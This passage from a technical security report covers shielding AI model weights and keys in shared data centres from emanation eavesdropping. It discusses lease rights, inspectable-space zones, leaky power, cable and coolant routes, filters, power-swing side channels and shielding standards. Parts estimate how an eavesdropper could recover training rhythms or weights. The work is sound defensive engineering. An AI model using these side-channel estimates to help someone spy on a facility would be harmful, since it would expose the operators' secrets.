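A right of first refusal lets the lab match another company's offer for the adjoining space. A right of first offer is weaker and requires the landlord to approach the lab before marketing the space. Large tenants do obtain such rights. Fluidstack secured a right of first offer on up to 1,000 megawatts of later phases when it leased 245 megawatts from Hut 8, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025). Neither right helps while the neighbour stays. Equinix's 12-year term came with three five-year extensions, so a lab next door might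 have waited 27 years for the space.

Buffer space works immediately, but the lab has to pay for it. In the hypothetical building described earlier, the racks were 3 metres from a neighbour behind a cinder block wall, and the lab needed a gap of nearly 13 metres to reach zone B. It could create that gap by renting a strip just under 10 metres deep on the far side of the wall. If the wall is 30 metres long, the strip covers about 290 square metres, or 3,100 square feet. Equinix's full rent in its first year was about $28 a month per square foot. At that rate, the strip would cost roughly $1 million a year. That price was for fully equipped space with backup power, so an empty strip should cost less, but prices have changed a great deal since 2009.

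A landlord's promise to leave the strip vacant is cheaper than renting it but less dependable. The lab could count the strip as inspectable space only if it had access within an hour. The contract should forbid the landlord from using the strip for storage or for other tenants' equipment. The lab may not have even rented space entirely to itself, since Equinix's landlord may maintain pipes, ducts and wires in the suite that serve other tenants.

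The Equinix lease offers a partial precedent for joint inspection. It lets the tenant examine the equipment that serves its suites and interview the landlord's staff, but only twice a year and during business hours, and the landlord has five business days to respond. This is useful for checking batteries but far too slow for finding a receiver, so a lab would need a standing right to walk through the landlord's areas at short notice, accompanied by a guard.

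Escorted access is little more than an inconvenience to the landlord. In the Equinix lease, the landlord agrees to try to bring a tenant's representative only when it enters in an emergency. A lab should instead ask for an escort on every routine visit, with an exception for fires and floods if a prompt inspection follows. Bishop and Kuschel describe leases in which the tenant takes over nearly all maintenance to keep the landlord out once the shell is complete. This suits a tenant with a whole building much better than one whose suite shares its cooling with the neighbours.

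The right to leave will probably meet the most resistance. Leases to very large customers often run for 15 to 20 years, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that tenants increasingly want termination rights, which can leave developers with empty buildings and lenders with greater exposure. A right to leave only after a specific event should be easier to accept. Equinix, for example, has the right to leave after an outage of 30 consecutive days, or after four outages of at least 12 hours within a year. A lab could define an equally specific event, such as a competitor taking the adjoining suite. Without such a right, a customer under H5's standard terms that leaves with two years remaining at $100,000 a month owes the full $2.4 million.

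A cheaper compromise is the right to move to another suite at the landlord's expense. H5 Data Centers and Switch already pay the direct costs when they relocate a customer for their own reasons, so the lab would only be asking for the right to start a relocation itself. Whichever right it gets, the lab also needs permission to stay while it prepares the new site, because it can't move a cluster overnight.

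The lab should settle its right to add shielding at the same time. Equinix needs consent for work such as drilling into the floor or ceiling, but its landlord approved specific alterations in principle when they signed the lease. The lab could ask for similar approval of shielded walls and filters, and for a decision on whether it must remove them when it leaves.

The larger the lab, the more of these rights it can get. Bishop and Kuschel note that limits on selling the property to competitors are contentious and uncommon where the tenant lacks leverage, and the same is probably true of limits on neighbours. A lab with a few racks should concentrate on notice, escorts and a ban on relocation, which cost the landlord almost nothing. A lab that takes most of a floor can reasonably press for all the rights in the table.

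### When a claim lapses

A claim to inspectable space can fail without any change inside the lab's suite. Suppose the eastern suite in the invented building is vacant, and the lab regularly inspects it with one of the landlord's guards. That suite is 20 metres deep, with another tenant behind a second cinder block wall. The nearest space the lab can't inspect on that side is then 23 metres from the racks, behind two walls that each weaken the signal by about 4 dB, which is equivalent to 58 metres in open air. The weakest direction is now west, where the site's fence is 40 metres away. If the lab can properly claim the ground up to that fence, its suite is in zone B.

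The landlord then lets the eastern suite. The lab loses its access, and the nearest unknown person is now 3 metres away behind one wall, equivalent to 4.8 metres. Zone B needs 20 metres, so the lab's suite falls to zone A. By the same rough arithmetic, a receiver at the new boundary would collect nearly 150 times as much power as one at the old boundary. The claim lapses when the new tenant first gets control of the room, even if it doesn't install a server for months.

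The effect is different if a new company replaces an existing neighbour. The lab could never inspect that suite, so the lab's distances and zone stay the same. However, the lab may have accepted the shared wall because it had checked the old neighbour and found, for example, a regional hospital. That judgement does not apply to the new company. It may also no longer hold if the hospital stays but starts renting out spare racks.

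The U.S. Air Force lets one map of the inspectable space serve every system inside the boundary, which saves work at first but means that a single new neighbour can invalidate the reviews for several clusters at once. A lab should repeat its review whenever the space changes size, and also when:

- a neighbour changes hands or begins to resell space;
- the landlord sells the building or replaces the company that runs it;
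- construction alters a wall, floor, corridor or duct near the suite;
- the lab moves its racks or installs a new generation of accelerators.

Equinix's landlord may rearrange corridors and doors and add storeys to the building, provided the changes don't materially impair the tenant's access or use. A tenant on the top floor could therefore gain neighbours overhead.

The lab should also check its neighbours on a schedule, because the landlord can only give notice of changes it knows about. H5 Data Centers renews its service orders for a year at a time by default, and a customer can end one by giving 30 days' notice before the renewal date. A landlord on those terms may have only a month's warning that a cage is about to change hands. A lab next to small colocation customers should therefore do a survey at least once a year, and a quarterly check of the occupants, with a walk around the floor,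 would be safer.

The lab also needs to decide in advance what to do between a lapse and the next approved review. It can move the key servers quickly because there are few of them, and it can change the keys they held. It can stop serving a secret model from the affected racks and send the work to another site. Ordinary services with no path to the weights can keep running where they are.

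## Power, cable and pipe routes under the landlord's control

A lab can leak signals through the metal that connects its suite to the rest of the building, even if it has thick walls and helpful neighbours. To find these routes, the lab should trace each conductor from the racks to the first point where the landlord or another tenant could attach an instrument. For power, that point may be a panel just outside the suite.

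A signal gets onto a conductor in two ways. It can flow there directly, as when noise from a server's circuits travels back down the power cord. It can also cross a gap, because the changing current in a RED circuit creates a field that a nearby cable, pipe or ground wire picks up like an antenna. The signal can then cross another gap, so a RED server might contaminate the landlord's sensor cable through a pipe that runs beside both.

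### Power feeds and the 100 kVA rule

Inside its suite, a lab can put its RED equipment on separate circuits, which the U.S. Air Force calls RED power. The Air Force keeps BLACK equipment off those circuits if the equipment's signal lines leave the inspectable space, since noise from a server could pass into the BLACK device and out along its network cable. A landlord's networked thermostat plugged into a spare outlet in the lab's rack would create this path. The separation ends at the panel or backup supply where the lab's circuits join those of other tenants.

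Under the NSA's 1995 guidance, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-95, the lab does not need filters if the facility transformer is inside the inspectable space and carries an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes (kVA). For modern servers, one kVA is close to one kilowatt.

If the lab's suite draws an average of 2 megavolt-amperes (2,000 kVA), it passes the load test by a factor of 20. It still fails on location, whatever its load, if the transformer sits in an electrical room that the landlord's contractors and other tenants' electricians use.

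A landlord could read the same document differently. In its lists of recommendations, NSA says only that power lines should stay within the inspectable space when the average load is *under* 100 kVA, and that a specialist should otherwise consider filters. Read alone, that sentence doesn't cover a 2,000 kVA suite. The U.S. Air Force version does cover one, and waives filtering if the lines stay inside the inspectable space up to a point where the average load exceeds 100 kVA and the voltage is at least 10,000 volts. In most buildings, that point is on the utility side of the main transformer.

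The voltage condition also excludes the small transformer that a suite's distribution unit often contains. A salesperson could describe it as "your transformer", but it works at a few hundred volts. The table applies the stricter version to four supplies.

| Supply | Average load | Main transformer | Filtering waived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite on a shared transformer | 2,000 kVA | Shared electrical room | No, because of location |
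| Suite with a small transformer in its distribution unit | 2,000 kVA | Shared electrical room | No, because of location and voltage |
| Suite with its own main transformer | 2,000 kVA | Locked room inside the inspectable space | Yes |
| Key servers with their own main transformer | 20 kVA | Locked room inside the inspectable space | No, because of load |

The last row shows a hidden drawback of moving a lab's key servers to a better protected room. If the servers run on a small separate supply there, they lose an exemption they might have had as part of the cluster.

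Passing the load test is also weaker evidence than it was in 1995. NSA doesn't explain the figure of 100 kVA, but a plausible reason is that a supply that large fed many different machines, whose signals obscured one another. A few racks of AI hardware now draw as much. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Each pair of racks holds 72 GPUs with a limit of 1,020 watts apiece, or 73 kilowatts before counting other processors and network equipment. The panels that feed the racks carry an average of about 170 kilowatts each. One of these panels would pass the load test while supplying only a few racks, all possibly working on the same job.

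### Filters, transformers and backup supplies

A power filter uses coils and capacitors to pass the low-frequency mains current and block higher-frequency signals. According to NSA, one large filter for a whole suite costs more and generally works less well than filters on individual machines or cabinets. Heavy current can saturate the coils, which then stop blocking properly. NSA also says that power filters are not "an assured method" of suppressing emanations.

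Filters also fail if they are too close to the equipment. The RED signal that a filter removes from the wire can travel through the air and return to the wire on the far side. The U.S. Air Force therefore puts filters outside the protected space the equipment needs, or shields the supply wiring out to the edge of that space. For unrated servers the space extends 20 to 100 metres, so a lab in a small suite has to shield the wiring. If a server already has a filter, adding another may block less than expected because the two can interact.

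The lab also has to specify the right frequencies for the filter. According to the Air Force, a filter usually reaches full strength at ten times the frequency where it starts working. The ripple that revealed neighbours' activity in the colocation voltage experiments began at 40,000 hertz, so a filter meant to block it fully should start working at about 4,000 hertz. The purchase order should state this starting frequency, and an engineer should test the filter at full load.

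An alternative is an isolation transformer, which passes power between two coils through a magnetic field, without a direct connection for a signal to follow. The NSA considers a transformer with three internal shields very effective and recommends putting it as close to the equipment as possible. In some models the two sides share a neutral or ground conductor, which removes much of the benefit, so the lab should check the wiring diagram before buying.

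The landlord's uninterruptible power supply may already provide some isolation. A solid-state unit converts incoming alternating current to direct current and then generates new alternating current, which should remove most stray signals. The U.S. Air Force says that a battery bank connected across the direct-current stage gives excellent filtering, but it also found that most small units made for single machines do little to weaken emanations, and a few amplify them. Rotating units, in which a motor drives a generator, can leak if the two share a shaft or housing.

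In a shared building, the position of the supply matters more than its type. If several tenants draw from the output of one supply, it isolates them from the utility but not from one another. Many supplies have an economy mode that skips the conversion and connects the load straight to the mains. A lab that relies on the landlord's supply should find out which other tenants share its output and get a written promise that economy mode will stay off.

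For a few key servers, it may be simpler to buy equipment that already meets the strictest emission limit. Its internal filters let it run on ordinary BLACK power, but the Air Force says it costs roughly ten times as much to maintain as the standard version.

### Grounding

Filters remove unwanted signals by diverting them to ground, and tenants in a colocation building share the same ground. Electrical codes require the landlord to connect racks, pipes and structural steel to one safety system, so that a fault trips a breaker before anyone is electrocuted. NSA warns that a signal diverted into this system may return to its source through several branches and radiate from the conductors along the way. Some of those conductors could run behind another tenant's rack.

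The lab can't just disconnect the ground, but it can install an isolation transformer that creates a new grounding point for its own equipment, separate from the supply-side ground wire. NSA based this advice on the electrical code of the time, so an electrician has to confirm that current rules allow it. A contractor can later undo the separation by connecting the two grounds with a single wire, perhaps thinking somebody forgot it.

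Another remedy is a large conducting grid under the equipment, which gives signals an easy path back to their source. NSA says the leads to this grid should be no longer than a twentieth of the wavelength of the highest frequency of concern. That is 1.5 metres at 10 megahertz, but less than a centimetre at 2,000 megahertz, near the clock speed of a modern GPU. A lead that short can't connect a rack to the floor, and a longer one may act as an antenna at those frequencies. Grounding can therefore help with lower-frequency signals, but the lab needs shielding for the highest frequencies.

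### Copper, fibre and shared risers

The simplest remedy for copper is distance. Besides the one metre between ordinary RED equipment and outgoing BLACK lines, NSA's 1995 guidance recommends keeping RED and BLACK wires 5 centimetres apart, or 15 centimetres if they run in parallel for more than 30 metres. The wider gap is needed because a signal is more likely to cross between wires over a long parallel run. RED and BLACK wires should not share a conduit or tray.

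These distances are awkward in a data hall, where cable trays often run less than a metre above the racks. The U.S. Air Force allows as little as 5 centimetres between RED equipment and a shielded BLACK line. It also wants installers to ground the shield at both ends, because grounding only one end makes the shield about 75% less effective. NSA generally agrees but warns that grounding both ends can create a loop that itself carries emanations, in which case it suggests grounding only one end or switching to fibre.

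Fibre is the better choice for almost every line that leaves the suite. Glass doesn't pick up radio signals or conduct current, and the equipment at the far end rebuilds the data as clean ones and zeros, which tends to discard any weak stray signal that got into the transmitter. The problem is usually the cable around the fibre. Many cables contain a steel strength member or metal armour, and NSA treats a RED fibre cable with either one like copper. The lab should order cable with no metal parts and check that the contractor installs it. A metal conduit can also carry a signal out, even when the cable inside it has no metal.

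The landlord controls the riser, and its contractors add and move cables there for every tenant, so a 15-centimetre gap left at installation may be gone a year later. No colocation operator seems to publish rules for separating tenants' cables to limit signal leakage, so the lab has to ask for drawings and inspect the riser. It should also check for copper cables left by previous tenants. The U.S. Air Force wants unused cables removed, or at least bundled and grounded, because they can pick up a signal in one room and carry it to another.

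An unencrypted line should never enter a shared riser, even if it only connects two of the lab's suites on different floors. If a RED line has to run out of sight, the Air Force requires irregular inspections, daily for top secret information and weekly for secret. Few landlords would open a riser that often for one tenant. Encrypting the link at both ends avoids this problem, but the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also requires hardened, alarmed conduit for all traffic that leaves a Red Zone from a Weight Enclave, including encrypted traffic between buildings. To meet that requirement in a shared riser, the lab would probably need a separate conduit and access to its alarm.

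Data has to be encrypted inside the suite, well before the cable reaches the meet-me room. The U.S. Air Force considers encryption equipment an excellent barrier to stray signals, but warns that a carelessly installed modem on the equipment's outgoing side can defeat that barrier. If the modem is beside a RED server, it can pick up unencrypted signals and send them out on a line meant to carry only encrypted data. If the encryptor is in the right place and the fibre has no metal parts, someone in the meet-me room could still copy the encrypted traffic and measure its volume, but would get almost nothing from emanations.

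### Building sensors and controls

Smoke detectors, temperature probes, leak sensors, door readers and power meters usually belong to the landlord, and they sit closer to the racks than any neighbour. Their copper cables often run to a panel that serves several tenants. The NSA treats alarm wiring as a possible fortuitous conductor and warns that public address loudspeakers can work as microphones and carry conversations out of the room.

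The U.S. Air Force requires a shield on such cables within about a metre of RED equipment and puts them in separate conduits. The cables need no filters if they stay inside the inspectable space for their whole length. In a shared building they almost never do, so the lab should ask for a filter or a short fibre link where each cable crosses the boundary. Fire regulations may forbid changes to detectors and alarm circuits, and a technician who replaces a faulty sensor may leave the filter off. The lab's staff should check each cable after every maintenance visit. Wireless sensors would not need these cables, but NSA says wireless systems should be prohibited in all cases.

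The sensors also leak information through their ordinary readings of the room, not just through stray signals. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues read important power equipment as often as every three seconds. A landlord with similar meters could see when a large job started, stopped or crashed without an antenna, though readings three seconds apart can't show a training rhythm that repeats every second. The lab can't stop the landlord from metering its power, but the contract can limit how often the landlord takes readings, how long it keeps them and who sees them.

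### Ducts and cooling pipes

Liquid cooling makes it impossible to follow NSA's recommendation that pipes at poorly protected sites be kept a metre from RED equipment. The coolant flows through metal plates pressed against the chips, then through pipes that run through the building to the landlord's cooling plant. Rubber or plastic hoses inside the rack may interrupt the metal path, but racks differ, so the lab should check whether the model it plans to buy has them.

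The usual remedy is to replace a short piece of the pipe or duct with a non-conductive section at the boundary of the inspectable space. Safety codes take precedence, and some forbid plastic in sprinkler systems or pressurised pipes, while others require electricians to bond metal pipework to the building's ground. NSA accepts that isolation is not always practical and suggests moving the equipment or grounding the pipe instead.

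A non-conductive section can fail even where codes allow it. The U.S. Air Force describes how a hollow metal pipe can guide radio waves along its interior, as a speaking tube guides sound. At the break, the waves leave one open end and enter the other. The remedy is to offset the two ends so that they don't face each other. How low a frequency can travel this way depends on the size of the opening:

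lowest frequency = speed of light ÷ (2 × width of the duct)

An air duct 60 centimetres wide carries frequencies above about 250 megahertz, and the signals from a modern processor are well above that limit. An air-filled round pipe 10 centimetres across carries only frequencies above roughly 1,760 megahertz. Coolant changes that limit, absorbs some of the signal and conducts electricity slightly, so engineers should measure the finished pipe with liquid in it.

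Distance is the more serious problem. The Air Force warns that a signal can jump across a break in a pipe if the break is too near the equipment, as it can with a filter. On a base, the boundary might be 100 metres away. In the invented suite described earlier, it is a cinder block wall 3 metres from the racks, while unrated servers need 20 to 100 metres. Breaks and filters at that wall would be of limited use without radio shielding around the racks or the room.

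A plastic pipe through a shielded room's metal wall leaves a hole in the shield, so builders often use a metal pipe and join it to the wall all the way around. Thiergart and colleagues require that ventilation, power and fire-suppression lines keep the perimeter intact, but don't say how. The lab should have one engineer design the shield and the pipe crossings together, since the right crossing depends on whether there is a shield.

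Some cooling designs don't need coolant pipes that leave the hall. At Meta's site, which has no building-wide liquid cooling, each rack of GPUs is next to two cooling racks that release the heat into the room's air, according to Ardestani and colleagues. The air ducts remain, though, and the extra racks take up floor space. A heat exchanger in the lab's suite keeps the lab's coolant separate from the landlord's, but the exchanger's metal parts can still connect the two sets of pipes electrically.

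A lab can do little about the building's frame. Metal studs in the suite's walls may continue into the next room and carry signals there. The Air Force says the studs are usually not a problem, and rebuilding a wall to remove them is probably not worthwhile unless a test finds a signal on them.

### Power swings that pass through filters

The 100 kVA rule and the filters are meant to stop signals that carry data. They do not hide how much power the lab uses or the rhythm of its training runs. Ardestani and colleagues report that the synchronised pauses in training add up to power swings across the whole Meta site, large enough to threaten grid stability and possibly damage power equipment.

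Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, say that a GPU's power can fall from peak to idle within milliseconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster swings, 5 to 30 times a second, within the slower training cycle. Measurements of whole sites are scarce. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) notes that no data from the next generation of AI sites was public, and *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) had to build a synthetic site from GPU measurements. The Meta paper is the best public evidence that the swings persist across a whole site, but it describes a site with one owner.

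A little arithmetic shows why a filter can't remove them. Suppose a suite's current moves smoothly between full and half strength once a second, on a 60-hertz supply. With time *t* in seconds, the current is:

(0.75 + 0.25 cos 2π*t*) × cos 120π*t* = 0.75 cos 120π*t* + 0.125 cos 122π*t* + 0.125 cos 118π*t*

The three terms on the right are currents at 60, 61 and 59 hertz. Power swings at 30 hertz would add components at 30 and 90 hertz. A filter that starts working at 4,000 hertz passes all of these, because it has to let 60-hertz power reach the servers. The main transformer passes them too, wherever it is. A suite can therefore meet the 1995 rule and still reveal the timing of the power swings in its training runs.

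How clearly a neighbour would see that rhythm depends on the wiring they share. If a suite's load rises and falls by 1 megawatt on a 480-volt, three-phase supply, the current in each conductor changes by about 1,200 amperes. Across a shared resistance of 0.0001 ohms, that changes the voltage by 0.12 volts. This is many times larger than the voltage changes in the colocation experiments, so it should be easier to detect. However, nobody has published a test, and a backup supply would correct some of the change.

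Ordinary backup supplies probably do little to smooth the swings in power draw. In normal operation, a supply draws roughly as much power as it delivers, so a rise in the servers' load reaches the input almost at once. Its batteries smooth the load only if the controls are set to use them that way. No one seems to have published measurements of how much the backup supplies in a working hall reduce the swings from AI training.

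A shared battery has enough capacity to smooth a tenant's power use. Covering a 1-megawatt dip for half a second takes about 0.14 kilowatt-hours, less than a thousandth of what a battery needs to run a 2-megawatt suite for five minutes. But the battery would have to do this 86,400 times a day. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) points out that repeated charging wears batteries out, and that backup power and grid services compete for the same capacity. A landlord has little reason to accept that wear on shared batteries to protect one tenant's privacy.

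*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists software, power smoothing built into the GPUs, and storage in the racks as other options. Meta chose software, and Ardestani and colleagues ran a small program on each GPU that does pointless calculations whenever the real work pauses, drawing up to 800 watts. The program removed the training pulses across the whole site and slowed the real work by less than 3%. *EasyRider* avoids wasting this electricity by putting filters and energy storage in the rack, but Jensen and colleagues have tested it only on a 10-kilowatt prototype, far less than one of Meta's racks uses.

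Where power is smoothed matters as much for secrecy as how well it is smoothed. Smoothing in the GPUs or racks protects every wire from there out to the grid. The hybrid storage system in the 2025 synthetic study connects where the whole data center meets the grid, which would help the utility but leave the power swings on the wires between tenants. A landlord's claim that its building "smooths AI loads" is therefore of little use to a lab until the lab knows where the equipment is.

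Engineers also design these systems to protect the grid, which is an easier goal than hiding from an eavesdropper. If smoothing made the swings 100 times smaller, a listener could still recover a regular pattern by averaging 10,000 cycles, because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of cycles. At one cycle a second, that would take less than three hours. Irregular cycles would make this harder.

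Smoothing also does not hide how long a run lasts. To look busy between runs, 1,000 idle GPUs would have to draw up to 800 kilowatts for pointless calculations. Few labs would pay for that to conceal a training schedule. A lab should use smoothing software if it has other reasons to, and test it with a meter fast enough to record the power swings. It should also assume that the landlord and anyone on the same supply can tell when it is training.

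### A checklist of routes

For each route, the lab has to decide whether to own it, lease it exclusively, filter or isolate it, or accept it as exposed. It should settle any ownership or exclusive lease before signing, because these options depend on the landlord's plant and drawings. It should accept any conductor that nobody can trace as exposed.

| Route | Decision | What to check |
|---|---|---|
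| Circuits and distribution units in the suite | Own | No landlord device shares a RED circuit |
| Encryptors and their outgoing equipment | Own | They are inside the suite, with the outgoing side at least a metre from RED servers |
| Main transformer | Lease exclusively | The room is inside the inspectable space, and the average load is at least 100 kVA |
| Backup power supply | Lease exclusively | No other tenant draws from its output, and economy mode is off |
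| Conduit in the riser | Lease exclusively if aiming for SL5 | The lab receives the alarm signal, and no unencrypted line enters the riser |
| Power feed from shared plant | Filter | An engineer has tested the filter at full load, from 40,000 hertz upwards |
| Ground connection | Isolate if current codes allow | No stray wire joins the lab's ground to the supply side's |
| Outgoing copper and sensor cables | Replace with fibre, or filter | The fibre cable has no metal parts, and each filter is still there after maintenance |
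| Cooling pipes and air ducts | Isolate, together with any shielding | The ends of each break are offset, and a test with coolant in the pipes finds no signal |
| Safety ground, structural steel and wall studs | Accept as exposed | A test finds no RED signal on them beyond the suite |
| Encrypted fibre in the meet-me room | Accept as exposed | The lab can tolerate others seeing how much traffic it sends |
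| Total power use and its rhythm | Accept as exposed, or smooth at the GPU or rack | The contract limits the landlord's meter readings |

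## Comparing cages, private suites, private halls and dedicated buildings

Only a dedicated building can keep strangers far from a lab's racks in every direction, and only if the lab controls the electrical rooms and the surrounding ground. In a private hall, the nearest stranger is often on the floor above or below, while in a suite or cage they may be a few metres away on the same floor. A lab that wants strong protection against emanations without its own building therefore needs shielding, and for modern AI racks a shielded room will usually work better than shielded racks.

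### The four spaces on the same points

| | Cage | Private suite | Private hall | Dedicated building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unknown person sideways | About a metre away, behind mesh | A few metres away, behind a wall | In a corridor, riser or adjoining hall | At the site line, or in a room the landlord keeps |
| Nearest unknown person vertically | Above and below | Above and below | Above and below, except in a single-storey building | None |
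| Power and cable routes | Landlord controls nearly all of them | Lab controls the circuits inside | Lab may get its own backup supply, but seldom the risers | Lab can control them up to the site line if the lease includes the electrical rooms |
| Landlord access | Staff walk past at all hours | Staff enter to maintain shared services | Visits are fewer and easier to escort | Lab can limit visits by doing its own maintenance |
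| Time to occupy | Weeks to months | Months | Months to a year or more | Often years for a new building |
| Cost | Smallest bill, usually the highest price per kilowatt | Moderate bill | Large bill | Largest commitment, usually the lowest price per kilowatt |
| Room to grow | Spare floor in the same room | The adjoining suite, if vacant | Until the hall runs out of power or cooling | Until the site runs out of power |

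The times and relative costs are rough planning assumptions. Both depend on whether the landlord has vacant space with power available, and a lab should replace them with dates and prices from written offers.

A cage suits a company whose machines hold nothing worth eavesdropping on, and it's the easiest space to move out of. Its mesh can't be relied on as radio shielding, though people often assume it can because it is metal. Radio waves pass easily through an opening wider than about half their wavelength. Mesh with 5-centimetre openings therefore lets through frequencies above about 3,000 megahertz and weakens slightly lower ones very little. A 2-metre gap along the edge of a door lets through frequencies above about 75 megahertz. Unless somebody has measured the cage, the lab should assume that it provides no attenuation.

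A suite is the smallest space in which a lab can sensibly build a shielded room. The best suites are at the end of the ground floor, with their own backup power supply and an adjoining room that the lab also rents. Labs are more likely to forget to survey the ceiling than the side walls. Pipes and ducts serving the neighbours may also run through the suite, giving the landlord a reason to enter. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* (In Compliance Magazine) recommends routing such services around a shielded space, because every extra pipe through the shield is another place for signals to leak.

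A private hall works best in a single-storey building, where no other tenant is above or below. The hall's tenant also uses enough power to bargain for a separate transformer and backup supply. Without them, a "single-tenant" hall may share a backup supply with the hall next door, so a neighbour can measure the power line without entering the room.

A dedicated building gives the lab the most control and the most room to expand. It can still provide less protection than expected if the landlord keeps control of the electrical rooms or another company's building stands just beyond the fence. The lab also needs enough staff to use its control. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows only people with the highest level of vetting to enter a Red Zone unescorted, and requires them to escort everyone else continuously. If the landlord's electricians work there every day, the lab has to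 supply an escort each time.

### The invented suite in four versions

The hypothetical second-floor suite had an unknown tenant 3 metres to the east behind cinder block, other tenants 6 metres above on a concrete floor, and a fence 40 metres to the west. To compare the four spaces, suppose also that the tenant downstairs can fix an antenna to its ceiling, 1.5 metres below the lab's racks. The concrete floor between them weakens signals by about 20 dB. In the cage version, a neighbour can come within 1.2 metres. In the hall and building versions, the fence is at least 40 metres away on every side, and the lab can properly claim the ground inside it.

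| Space | Sideways | Above | Below | Weakest direction | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage | 1.2 m | 60 m | 15 m | Sideways | A, and under 8 m |
| Private suite | 4.8 m | 60 m | 15 m | Sideways | A, and under 8 m |
| Hall taking the whole floor | 40 m | 60 m | 15 m | Below | A |
| Dedicated building | 40 m | No neighbour | No neighbour | Sideways | B |

All distances are open-air equivalents. By this arithmetic, a neighbour of the cage could collect 16 times as much power as a neighbour of the suite. Renting the whole floor removes both neighbours but leaves the lab in zone A because of the antenna downstairs. If the concrete weakens signals by only 12 dB, the lower of the Air Force's two figures, the equivalent distance to the floor below falls from 15 metres to 6.

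If the landlord could offer the same hall on the ground floor, with solid earth underneath and the same 6 metres to the tenants above, the weakest direction would be towards the fence. The hall would then be in zone B, like the dedicated building, for roughly the same rent. It would still be a common wall facility, with other tenants upstairs. The riser could undo the improvement if other tenants' contractors can work there unescorted, because they would be 5 metres from the racks behind cinder block, which is an equivalent distance of about 8 metres.

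A dedicated building can lose its rating just as easily. Suppose the landlord keeps an electrical room 10 metres from the racks, behind cinder block, and the lab can't enter it without a day's notice. The equivalent distance in that direction is about 16 metres, which puts the whole building in zone A. A neighbouring building outside the fence would not change the zone, but it would give an eavesdropper a comfortable place to work unseen.

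### What NSA 94-106 requires

The SL5 draft requires shielded racks for systems in Weight Enclaves to meet NSA 94-106, the NSA's 1994 *Specification for Shielded Enclosures*. It sets out how well a metal enclosure must block radio signals and how its builder must prove it. The required attenuation varies with frequency and reaches 100 dB (a reduction to one ten-billionth of the power) at 10 gigahertz, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*.

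Low-frequency magnetic fields are the hardest to block. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a template for US military building contracts, suggests 60 dB of shielding against them at 14 kilohertz, rising to 100 dB at 200 kilohertz. For electric fields and ordinary radio waves, it suggests 100 dB up to 10 gigahertz.

To test an enclosure, engineers put a transmitter on one side of the metal and a receiver on the other. NSA prefers the transmitter inside, which imitates signals leaking out from equipment. They test magnetic fields from 1 kilohertz to 1 megahertz, electric fields from 1 kilohertz to 10 megahertz, and radio waves at 100 megahertz, 400 megahertz, 1 gigahertz and 10 gigahertz. They move the antennas around the whole door frame and every duct, filter and accessible joint, and test at least once for every 180 square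 feet (17 square metres) of surface. The worst reading counts as the attenuation of the whole enclosure, so a supplier can't average a bad reading at the door with good readings at the walls.

A claim that a product meets the specification can still mislead a buyer. A builder that does not assemble the enclosure on site may test a similar sample at its own plant, so a shielded rack could qualify before anyone has cut holes in it for a tenant's coolant pipes. The test frequencies also stop at 10 gigahertz, whereas the fastest links between modern accelerators signal at tens of gigahertz. The lab should pay for a test of the finished enclosure at extra frequencies, with the filters carrying their normal load and coolant flowing.

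The zone method calls for far less than 100 dB. The invented suite would need about 30.5 dB on its eastern side to reach zone C. The U.S. Air Force standard for shielded rooms is 50 dB, plus 10 dB to allow for wear. Anyone who wants more must justify it with evidence of unusually strong emanations.

The published attacks on model weights also suggest that 50 dB of shielding would be a strong barrier. Horvath and colleagues needed two million recordings to partly identify one weight from a metre away with no shielding. By the same rough scaling as for distance, 50 dB would raise that to 200 billion recordings, which would take more than six years to collect at 1,000 a second.

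The better argument for 100 dB is that shields deteriorate. If a worn door seal reduces shielding by 40 dB, an enclosure that started at 100 dB still meets the Air Force figure, but one that started at 50 dB is left with 10 dB, less than a reinforced concrete wall provides. The case for 100 dB is also stronger for keys than for weights, because nobody has published how strongly keys leak from AI servers. The SL5 draft leaves open whether a reduced specification would be enough, but it probably would be for a well-maintained room that protects only weights.

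### What doors, cables and coolant do to a shield

A shielded door seals against its frame with rows of springy metal strips called finger stock, which bend, break and collect dirt. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications require latches and hinges that survive 10,000 openings without loss of attenuation. NSA expects an enclosure to keep its performance for at least five years with routine maintenance. Ten thousand openings over five years is between five and six a day. A door that technicians open 50 times a day would reach 10,000 openings in 200 days.

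The Air Force wants staff to inspect a heavily used door every day, inspect the rest of the shield every year and repeat the full test every three years. A lab can reduce wear on the door by putting equipment that needs frequent attention outside the shielded room.

Doors also have to block sound and resist intruders, and those aims conflict with radio shielding. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that no door on the market meets both the usual acoustic requirements for a SCIF and the radio performance of NSA 94-106. Fitting an approved high-security lock to a shielded door usually means modifying the lock, which voids its security rating. The usual solution is a small vestibule with a lockable acoustic door on one side and a radio-shielded door on the other. The SL5 draft already requires a vestibule with interlocking doors at every Red Zone entrance, so a lab that plans for both needs from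 the start could meet them with one vestibule.

Fibre can pass through the shield in a narrow metal tube, which blocks radio waves too long to travel along it. Power lines are harder to protect. NSA requires filters that provide 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kilohertz upwards. By the Air Force's rule of thumb, such a filter has to start working at around 100 hertz, not far above the 60-hertz mains, and large currents make it bulky and hot. Even this filter would let through the slow changes in power draw during a training run.

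Ordinary building work damages shielding. Contractors hang pipes and ducts from threaded rods in the ceiling, and In Compliance Magazine warns that this can put hundreds or thousands of holes through a shield. Drywall screws also make holes in the shielding in the walls.

Coolant lines cause two problems that an air-cooled room does not have. A metal pipe welded to the shield all the way around can block radio waves if it is narrow enough, but liquid inside it lets lower frequencies through. For a round pipe:

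lowest frequency in gigahertz = 17.6 ÷ (diameter in centimetres × √*ε*)

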